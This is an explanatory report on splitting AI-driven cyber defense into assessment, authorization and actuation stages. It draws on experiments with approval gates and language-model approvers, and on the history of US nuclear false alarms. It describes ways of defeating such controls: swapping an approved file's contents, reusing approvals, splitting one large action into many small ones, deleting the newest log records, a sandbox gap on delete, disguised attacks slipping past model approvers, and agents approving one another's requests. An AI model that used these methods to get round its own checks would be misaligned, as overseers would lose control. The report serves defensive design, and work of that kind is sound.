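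Jing counted every request for human approval as approved, assuming that a captured agent would grant its own request. Under this rule, the sandboxed version still allowed 23 percent of the openly dangerous operations. Fewer attacks would succeed if an attentive person reviewed the requests.

The 7.7 percent figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks on a copy of the real system, 5 of the 66 with a usable result had an effect, or 7.6 percent. The close match is partly luck, because for those 66 attacks the model had predicted 3 percent and missed all five that succeeded. Switching the sandbox off gave stronger evidence for it. Of the 88 attacks with valid results both with and without the sandbox, 45 were refused with it on and executed with it off, and none showed the reverse.

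One of the five successes was a genuine escape. The sandbox blocked writing outside the permitted folder on every disk volume, but it blocked deleting only on the volume that held the folder. One command therefore deleted a decoy file on another volume. Jing had assumed that a program that could not write to a location also could not delete files there, and reports no fix.

All six refusals of legitimate tasks came from the sandbox, not the gate, because the two had different lists of permitted folders. The gate allowed work in a temporary area that wasn't on the sandbox's list, so the executor had a valid approval but could not act. The hospital could have the same problem if the authorizer approves isolating a server that the switches' own limits protect. The worm would then keep spreading even though each component worked as designed.

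### Tying an approval to one exact action

Jing's tests also exposed faults that design reviews had missed in the hand-off from authorization to actuation. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, and the executor checked only that the description had not changed. An agent could get approval to run a harmless file, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. Two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file.

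To fix this, Jing had the gate record a digest of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any part of the file changes. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file and stops if the two codes differ. With this check, none of the seven attacks ran. Across all 31 attacks on the approval process, the check raised the share blocked from 61 to 90 percent, so about three still got through.

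Another version blocked 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, and all of them once Jing made every approval valid for a single use. The executor marks each approval as used. If a separate program did this and failed, an old approval could become valid again without anyone noticing.

A digest shows that the action is the one the gate approved, but not that it still makes sense, for instance after staff have cleaned the server. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the acting component recheck authorization when it executes a deferred action. Against a worm, a short expiry time gives some of the same protection with less delay.

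Exact approvals also let an attacker split one large action into many small ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes tying the need for approval to an action's effect. In Tallam's example, a customer-service agent needs approval for anything that pays out money, so it can't avoid the rule by turning a large refund into several small credits. The hospital could apply this to the total number of machines offline, since twenty approved isolations may do as much harm as a single order to shut down a ward. It would still need exact approvals to ensure each isolation targets the right machine.

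The log lost 9.7 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.3 percent when eight did. Jing stopped these losses by letting only one program write at a time, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Damaged lines also left gaps, because programs that read the log skipped them silently. Jing's remedy is a separate check that counts the damaged lines.

A log that was complete when written can also lose records later. In a test by Tallam, each record carried a code derived from the previous one, so a missing record would break the chain. This exposed 88.2 percent of deletions. The rest went undetected because they removed the newest records, which no later record refers to. Regularly noting the newest record in a separate place raised detection to 100 percent. At the hospital, an attacker would most want to delete the newest records during an attack.

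A programming error caused Jing's gate to refuse every request of two kinds. The error was harder to spot because the refusals looked like strictness in the totals, which made the system seem safer. In a defense system, a fault like this would cause missed threats. Jing designed the gate to refuse any request that no person answers within a fixed time. In the fault tests, however, the system held back in only 87.5 percent of cases, so even an explicit default needs testing.

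### Language models as approvers

A language model could judge proposals that the gate's rules don't cover. The simplest way to use one is to tell it to be careful. Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times.

Going by the majority of the five runs, Claude let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Claude held up one legitimate case in 30, and the others held up none.

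These results look worse than they are because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, even though the instruction told the models to seek approval. That scoring is fair if the agent answers its own requests, but not if a person does. GPT-6 Astra never refused, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers. Claude asked in 28 percent of its answers on legitimate tasks and DeepSeek in 63 percent, so a person handling their requests would face many needless questions.

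The models were also inconsistent. Jing used the setting that should make answers most repeatable, yet all five runs agreed on only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. An attacker whose proposal fails could submit it again. The hospital's authorizer would therefore need a record of earlier refusals, even if a fresh copy of the model handles each case.

A language model did better in a design that gave it a narrower job. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts an AI agent in a process that has no access to files or tools, so the agent can only propose actions to a second process. In the second process, fixed rules settle the clear cases. Pattern rules and a small classifier trained to recognize planted instructions check most of the rest. A separate language model judges the cases they leave unresolved and can pass a case to a person.

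This model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives only the proposed action and its contents. It is instructed to treat everything in them as material to judge, never as orders. It must also repeat a secret code in its answer. If the code is missing, the system blocks the action, because planted text may have taken over the answer.

Fokou tested the design with 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
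|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security, with the classifier checking everything | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

In the default setting, three attacks got through, all because the language model misjudged an action that could be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Fokou had deliberately withheld information about those circumstances because an attacker might use it to mislead the model. The hospital also gives up context to make its systems harder to mislead when it limits messages between them to fixed fields.

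In the maximum-security setting, 14 of the 18 false refusals came from the classifier, which was trained on examples of text and misclassified ordinary emails and file contents as attacks. An assessor that a hospital trains on published attack data could similarly misclassify the hospital's own backups.

Fokou's block rates probably overstate how well the design works. The test program sent harmful actions straight to the gate, with no live AI model acting as the attacker. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, and reports the results with those rules in place. New attacks would probably succeed more often. In one known gap, the gate checks the command that runs a script but doesn't read the script. A digest like Jing's would confirm that the script had not changed, but not that anyone had examined it.

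Earlier trials with live models could not show whether the gate helped, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request with or without it. The gate matters once a model no longer refuses, which is the situation Fokou tested.

Neither experiment included an approver that cooperates with the agent. An industry analysis that Jing cites warns that AI agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Yu and colleagues blocked the simplest version of this in a prototype for checking investment trades. Users with the right to approve exceptions could not approve them for trades they had submitted themselves. The rule compares identities, so it would not stop two copies of one model with separate accounts from approving each other's requests.

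### Dividing the work without dividing authority

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when designers divide a task among agents without an approval gate. It compares 13 arrangements, from a single agent to groups of five, on harmful requests from a malicious user. None of the agents had safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's own training. The main tests used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

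A single GPT-4o agent completed 10 percent of 100 browser tasks, such as sending a deceptive email. When a planner gave its plan to one executor, the completion rate fell to 5 percent. It rose to 38 percent when the planner divided the work between two specialists, one for clicking and filling in forms and one for scrolling and opening pages. With 100 tasks, the fall from 10 to 5 percent could easily be chance, but the rise to 38 percent is unlikely to be.

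The two-specialist version completed 95 percent of legitimate tasks, and the single agent completed 93 percent. A hospital that tested its defense only on normal work would therefore have preferred the two-specialist version, even though it was more dangerous.

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with other models, including several newer ones.

| Model | Single agent | Planner and one executor (two versions) | Planner and two specialists |
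|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0–3% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4–5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21–23% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29–34% | 42% |

Separating a planner from an executor helps some models but not others. For Qwen3-VL, it more than doubled the number of completed harmful tasks. Models with stronger safety training did well in almost every arrangement, so the choice of model mattered more than the arrangement.

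Counting only completed tasks also understates the risk for GPT-5.4. When its planner gave one executor a detailed list of steps, the system took at least one harmful step in 28 percent of the browser tasks, compared with 3 percent for the single agent. Most of these attempts failed before the task was complete. In a hospital, one harmful step may be enough, because cutting the wrong link does damage even if the rest of the plan fails.

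The ranking changed with the type of work. On 160 requests for malicious code, the worst arrangement for GPT-4o was a chain of agents that designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn. The chain completed 42.5 percent of the requests, compared with 9.4 percent for a single agent. It included a reviewer, but that agent was instructed to check whether the code was correct. An authorizer that checks only whether an isolation command has the right format would fail in the same way. GPT-5.4 completed none of the requests as a single agent and 1.2 percent in the chain.

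GPT-5.4 was less robust on 44 harmful desktop tasks. It completed 11 percent of them alone and 16 percent with a planner and one executor, a difference of two tasks.

### Did the specialists see only harmless pieces?

Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the rise in harm to fragmentation. In their software, each specialist starts with only the planner's latest instruction, such as "fill in this field", and has no reason to refuse because it never sees the request behind it. In a fourth arrangement, equal agents passed work among themselves and could see the overall goal. GPT-4o completed 7 percent of the harmful browser tasks in this arrangement, compared with 31 percent for a planner with four specialists.

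But fragmentation can't explain what the planner did, because the planner, unlike the specialists, saw the whole request. The single GPT-4o agent refused 75 of the 100 browser tasks at the planning stage and completed 10 of the other 25. With two specialists, the planner refused only 40, and the system completed 38 of the other 60. If the planner had still refused 75, the same completion rate among the rest would have produced about 16 completed tasks instead of 38. This estimate is rough, because the two planners let different tasks through, but it suggests that most of the increase in completed tasks came from the planner refusing less often.

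Giving the specialists more information didn't help either. When all five agents could read one another's actions and reasoning, which would usually reveal the goal, the share of tasks completed rose only from 31 to 33 percent.

A model whose job is to assign work may treat a request as a logistics problem and leave other models to judge whether it is harmful. Hagag and colleagues describe a similar gap in responsibility. But a planner that directed a single executor one step at a time still refused 82 percent of the tasks, so assigning steps is not enough to cause the drop in refusals. The experiment doesn't show why the planner refused less often when it had several specialists.

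Fragmentation is a reason for the hospital to give the authorizer the whole case, and the planner's behavior is a reason to make refusing an explicit part of the authorizer's job. Hagag and colleagues tested no policy gate or monitoring agent, so their results don't contradict Jing's. Their specialists had no assigned duty to refuse anything, whereas Jing's gate could refuse any action.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

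*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which protects against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent will follow them. CaMeL divides the work among models according to what each may read.

Jing and Tallam describe a design in which one model reads only the user's trusted request and decides which steps to take. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted data, such as the text of an email. Custom software runs the steps and applies rules about where each piece of information may go. If the user asks for a summary of an email, hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the model that chooses the steps never reads the email.

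CaMeL's security claim is a guarantee about these flows of information, not a measured rate of blocked attacks. Enforcing the guarantee makes the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, according to Tallam. Jing reports that Task Shield, a defense that checks whether each instruction and action serves the user's goal, completed about 70 percent of tasks on the same benchmark, and 2.1 percent of attacks succeeded. The teams ran separate tests, so the completion figures are not directly comparable.

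The hospital could use the same division at the hand-off from assessment to authorization. Staff would write the plan in advance: if the assessor reports a worm on a server, request a ten-minute isolation of that server. The assessor would read the logs but could fill in only the finding and the server's name, so an attacker could not use text planted in the logs to add an order to disconnect intensive care.

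Untrusted data could still make the finding false. An email assistant can take its goal from a trusted user, but a defense system has to react to what the attacker does, so untrusted data must influence whether the system acts. CaMeL's division keeps that data from changing the list of possible actions, but the hospital still needs to check whether the finding is true.

Yu and colleagues offer a partial answer for facts that ordinary software can supply. In their trading prototype, a language model chooses which calculation to run, but other software, never the model, collects the figures from the systems that produced them and passes them to the compliance check. The switches' packet counts could reach the hospital's authorizer in the same way.

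### What the extra checks cost in time

Fixed rules are fast enough for any worm, but a classifier or language model may be too slow. In Fokou's tests, the rules took under a millisecond. The classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly because of how the software loaded it, and Fokou expects a better version to need less than 0.05 seconds. The language model took a median of 2.1 seconds and almost 5 seconds in the slowest 1 percent of cases. A worm that spreads as fast as Slammer grows by about 19 percent in 2.1 seconds and by nearly half in 5.

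Tallam measured an average of 5 to 15 microseconds for a rule-based decision, even when the authority to act had passed through as many as 16 agents. The test simulated the agent and the systems that would carry out the decision, so it did not measure how long a complete response takes.

Searching the log can slow down an otherwise fast gate. Jing's gate originally searched the whole log to find an approval. Once the log reached 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach that length within a month or two. Searching backward from the newest entry cut the time for a recent approval to under a millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, so an attacker could slow the gate by repeatedly presenting very old approvals.

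Fokou limits the language model to 100 decisions a day by default, partly so that an attacker can't exhaust it with doubtful cases. An outbreak could use up the hospital's daily allowance within minutes, after which the system relies on its rules and classifier. Fokou considers the system safe in that state, but the language model accounted for 73 of the 280 blocked attacks in the breakdown by stage. No separate test shows what happens to attacks like these once the limit is reached.

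When Fokou's system refers a question to a person, it waits up to five minutes by default and refuses the action if no one has answered. A five-minute wait is too long for a worm like Slammer. The system saves a copy of files before changing or deleting them so that staff can undo a mistake, but the evaluation doesn't measure how well this works. Restoring a file is also easier than undoing the effects of a ward's lost connection.

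In a prototype by Yu and colleagues, components exchanged 27 messages to answer one question about an investment portfolio. Requests finished in under a minute, which is fast enough for checking a trade. The researchers did not evaluate security, performance or cost, so the prototype shows only that the boundaries between roles can be enforced.

### Whether people judge or defer

A hospital might have a person, rather than an AI system, authorize drastic steps. That person adds a check only if they sometimes disagree with the machine for good reasons. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's advice "automation bias" and rejecting it without good reason "algorithm aversion."

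*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, then could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence. A short introductory course could therefore leave hospital staff at the level of knowledge where people defer to AI most, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

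Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the AI advice was better calibrated than the public's. Military training may be the reason, but the researchers note that they can't prove it, and people who choose a military academy may already differ from others. The cadets were also students answering a survey, with no real aircraft at stake.

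Both experiments are relevant to the hand-off from assessment to authorization, but they probably make independent judgment easier than it would be in the hospital, because participants had to form an opinion before they saw the advice. A hospital official who receives the finding "worm, 90 percent" along with a button to approve the isolation may never form one. The hospital could copy the experiments' order by showing the official the evidence before the assessor's conclusion, though this would take more time.

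A more accurate assessor may also get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, a human parallel to the authorizer that always agrees.

The hospital's official may develop the opposite habit of refusing everything. In the earlier example, the assessor sends the authorizer ten mistaken findings a day and about one real worm a month. An official who refused them all would be right about 300 times for every worm missed, and would have little reason to check each finding closely.

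## The record of American nuclear warning and launch control

For decades the United States has divided its defense against nuclear attack into stages, with people making the main judgments. Around 1980, separate organizations detected missile launches, assessed them, authorized a response and stood ready to carry it out. Declassified papers describe several false alarms from those years, one almost minute by minute. These alarms are evidence about the hand-off from detection to assessment and, even more, about the hand-off from assessment to authorization. The missile crews' procedures show how designers protected the hand-off from authorization to actuation, though no real launch order has ever tested it.

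### From satellites to missile crews

Satellites scanned for the infrared glow of missile exhaust, and radars tracked objects flying toward North America. Both sent data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers combined the data, and its commander judged whether it indicated a threat. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. In normal circumstances only the president could authorize a nuclear strike, and crews in bombers, submarines and underground launch centers would have carried it out.

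A series of telephone conferences came between assessment and authorization. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the system for the Armed Services Committee, describes three levels. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at the four command posts compared what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started steps to help forces survive an attack. The third, a missile attack conference, added the president.

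The officers relied on confirmation by two kinds of sensor. A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, while a radar tracks a solid object, so few natural events can cause a false alarm in both. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust. Confirmation takes time, however. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the radars facing the Soviet Union would pick up long-range missiles only several minutes later. Those missiles needed about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines could need much less.

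The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars, called Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD, so an officer at SAC could check NORAD's report of a submarine attack against the sensors' own data. Such duplication lets an authorizer catch an assessor's mistakes. Data from the other radars reached the command posts only after NORAD had processed it.

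Hart and Goldwater recommended that one organization continue to decide whether the country was under attack and another manage the response. They reasoned that both jobs would have to be done in a moment of extreme pressure and that each involves different considerations. Nobody they interviewed disagreed, but they found that hardly anyone had formally studied the question, and they asked the Pentagon to find out whether the "intuitive conclusion" was correct.

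Hart and Goldwater were much less happy with how the Air Force had divided the system's upkeep. SAC managed the sensors, a second command managed communications, a third developed new equipment, and NORAD's American component kept little more than the command post and the job of interpreting the data. They wanted one commander to manage the equipment, although they found no sign that the split had caused the false alarms. A hospital could likewise give its four systems different jobs and still make one team responsible for maintaining them all, although that team would then be a shared source of failure.

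### One person authorizes, several execute

Two officers staffed each underground launch center for Minuteman missiles and were responsible for ten missiles. A launch order reached them as a coded message, which each officer decoded and compared with sealed codes from a safe. The safe had two locks, and each officer knew the combination to only one. It also held the two launch keys. After entering a code that unlocked the missiles, the officers had to turn their keys together, as the two-person rule required. A command from one launch center only started a timer, and crews elsewhere in the squadron could cancel the command before the time ran out. An immediate launch required two centers, and therefore four officers.

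A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s on weapons stationed in Europe, where it worried that an ally, a thief or a lone officer might use one. They separate credentials by withholding the code from the unit that holds the weapon. Submarine missiles had no such locks in 1980, so the Navy required several officers aboard to act together.

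A former launch officer has said that until 1977 the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman unlocking code to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If the account is true, the lock gave no protection, because everyone knew the code.

All these safeguards applied after the president had decided. The codes, keys and locks could establish that an order was authentic, but not that the president was sane or had judged correctly. The president could consult advisers, but no rule required anyone to agree. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him, reasoning that a launch officer did not need to know.

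Letting the crews judge the order would not have closed this gap, because a crew underground had no evidence about the attack or the president's state of mind and might have refused a justified order. A useful check would have required a second person with the president's information and the power to block the order. The hospital's actuator can enforce limits that no permission overrides, but the missile crews had no such limits to enforce.

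The rule that only the president could authorize a launch also had exceptions. According to Blair (2014), successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, so the military could still respond if an attack killed the president. Blair adds that Soviet leaders would not delegate this power and instead built a system that automated retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes that system, Perimeter, as semi-automatic. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missiles.

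Both countries were choosing what their forces would do by default if they heard nothing because the authorizer was dead or cut off. The American solution increased the number of people who could wrongly authorize a launch. The Soviet Perimeter system kept that number small but made much of the decision depend on conditions that engineers had set in advance.

### Eighteen months of conferences

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 through June 1980.

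| Conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, lists five threat assessment conferences, counting a false alarm on 6 June 1980 as one of them. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, places the alarm below that level, so the correct count is probably four.

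The chain used sensitive detectors and relied on people to assess the results. Some fires and atmospheric effects resemble missile exhaust in satellite data, and a detector that ignored every doubtful signal might miss a launch. There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. About one in 26 of all display conferences concerned a possible threat, and senior officers joined a call about once for every 37 possible threats.

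Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, so the duty officer did not raise the alarm further. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

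Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left to act. Like the hospital assessor's "worm, 90 percent", the phrase gave listeners nothing to check. Odom could have put the president on the line immediately, but the data were too uncertain to support a decision.

In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in an exercise. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the officers had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed the readiness of its forces two minutes before the conference began, without waiting for an assessment, and it did the same in June.

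### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. A simulated attack had entered the live warning system from a test, and the system automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

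The direct sensor feeds exposed the error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident in a memorandum that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference conclusively dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

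By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives a different account, in which bomber crews manned their aircraft and Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings.

Brzezinski later described a night when Odom woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates them to June 1980.

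Carter received Brown's explanation almost two weeks later, so the person with sole authority to launch was among the last to learn that the warning system had reported an attack. He wrote on the explanation that the incident was a serious mistake that officials should have reported to him at once. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, found the explanation impossible to follow and called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

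### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, and a NORAD chronology, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*. The times they give differ by about a minute.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
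|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it shows 200 |
| About 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| About 4 | SAC's screen has cleared; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; the screen then shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
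| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 | NORAD formally reports that it has no confidence in the warning |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's screens never showed an attack. SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The satellites and radars were working and detected nothing. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

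Nevertheless, the alarm lasted longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to reach the United States. Borning (1987) puts the cancellation at 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which probably refers to the order to shut down the engines. The crews stayed in their aircraft for almost another half hour.

The president's airborne command post also prepared to leave. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon two days later, the plane had taxied into position before the Pentagon watch officer told its crew to stop because the missiles had vanished from the screens. The Pacific Command's plane did take off and stayed in the air for several hours. According to Hart and Goldwater, it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

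It departed because the duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, which automatically started preparations for an incoming attack. Hart and Goldwater explain that all the command posts already considered the data false, and that the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The officers apparently had no equally authoritative way to announce that an alarm was over. A divided chain needs a message that cancels an alert at every stage, sent by a procedure that does not also trigger a response.

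### A line check that could report an attack

The fault was in the hand-off from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent them filler messages to show that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer that prepared the messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, an error that investigators blamed on a 46-cent chip.

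NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the corrupted numbers it was sending. An assessor may therefore reach the right conclusion and still pass on the wrong one, and designers of AI systems who test only the assessor's judgment would miss the fault.

The false alarm therefore came from a status signal meant to confirm that the line was working. NORAD later switched to a format that could report the state of the line but had no field for a missile count.

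An earlier warning had come on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup command post's screen showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared after six seconds, too soon for anyone to act, and NORAD started a technical investigation. NORAD made its first real attempt to catch the fault after 3 June, when it left its computers in the same arrangement, hoping to reproduce the error, and added a program to intercept it. The program did not intercept the error on 6 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles.

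Three days after the first alarm, while NORAD was looking for a fault it knew existed, SAC again sent its crews to start engines. This time NORAD reported within about four minutes that it had no confidence in the warning, and the display conference ended without being escalated. SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

The chip may not fully explain the false warnings. Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. A fault that replaced zeros with twos also does not easily explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the six missiles displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June.

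Rather than rely on replacing the chip, NORAD added software that checked each outgoing message against the data it was supposed to contain, and a screen that showed staff what the other command posts were receiving. The command posts kept a voice line open at all times. According to Budura, SAC would also no longer raise its readiness on an unconfirmed display from NORAD, but would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or SAC had direct data from the sensors.

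This last change required an assessment before SAC took its first step, starting bomber engines. Before June, SAC had standing permission to start engines at any sign of attack. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that some armed bombers were always in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Once the Air Force kept them on the ground, their crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft before takeoff.

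Starting engines is a reversible first step, like the hospital's ten-minute isolation, because a crew can shut them down again. Bombers already in flight could also turn back. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the bombers needed a direct order from the president to fly past a line in the far north.

But an adversary can see a reversible step and respond to it. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own, which the Americans would then detect. One official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Tass, the official Soviet news agency, said that for several minutes "the world was on the brink of a nuclear war". Hart and Goldwater firmly rejected such claims because an attack would have required many more steps after starting engines, all under senior control.

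### Human safeguards, organizational faults

Brown concluded that people had made the system safe. He told Carter that computers would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of them. The outcome supports him up to a point, since the officers reached the right conclusion in all four threat assessment conferences. Earlier, Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, reported seven false alarms between 1960 and 1978, and NORAD had assessed its confidence as "no" each time.

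Brown's phrase "human safeguards" leaves out the evidence that helped the officers. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that led the officers to reject the data in June: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. An officer with only one screen and no direct line to the sensors would have had just the second clue. Human judgment worked because the designers had given the people who would respond some evidence that did not come through NORAD.

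Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), thought the organization itself was at fault. He argued that complex systems will occasionally fail in ways nobody has planned for, and that the military made this worse by blaming a chip or an individual instead of its own design of the command system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the argument, the same false alarms could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Sagan also found that officials were slow to learn because they had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

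The papers give this reading considerable support. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, and its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the simulated attack appeared on the live screens, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site.

Brown told Carter in November that new rules on test computers had made a recurrence impossible. In March 1980, test data was taken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces one case to a radar's computer that treated a simulated target as real, and the other to an operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly on instructions from the United States. Officers supervising the tests quickly recognized both errors, and no forces reacted. The errors arose as data passed from detection to assessment, and they recurred because nothing in the data marked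 it as a test.

Some officials shared Sagan's concern at the time. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". But his reasons were partly political, including the hope of keeping a prominent critic of the administration busy over the summer.

Sagan's charge that the organization did not learn seems too strong for June 1980. NORAD launched no fighters that month, though it had the previous November. It later changed the message format and SAC's instructions, addressing the design well beyond the faulty part. The GAO, which had criticized NORAD's computers for years, blamed the alarms on operating procedures and too few software checks of outgoing messages. That diagnosis fits the evidence better than either the chip or human error alone. But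 NORAD made most of these repairs only after a fault had put crews in their aircraft, and a divided AI chain that works in seconds may not have a harmless first failure to learn from.

### Would a person catch a convincing mistake?

Having people in the loop did not keep the June alarms short. The officers worked through their procedures for half an hour, even though they could see on the same boards that the sensors had detected nothing. On 6 June they had good reason to suspect the computer, but SAC sounded the alarm anyway because its controller was following the rule that every warning calls for action. A person applying a rule that assumes an attack may come at any moment adds little judgment of their own.

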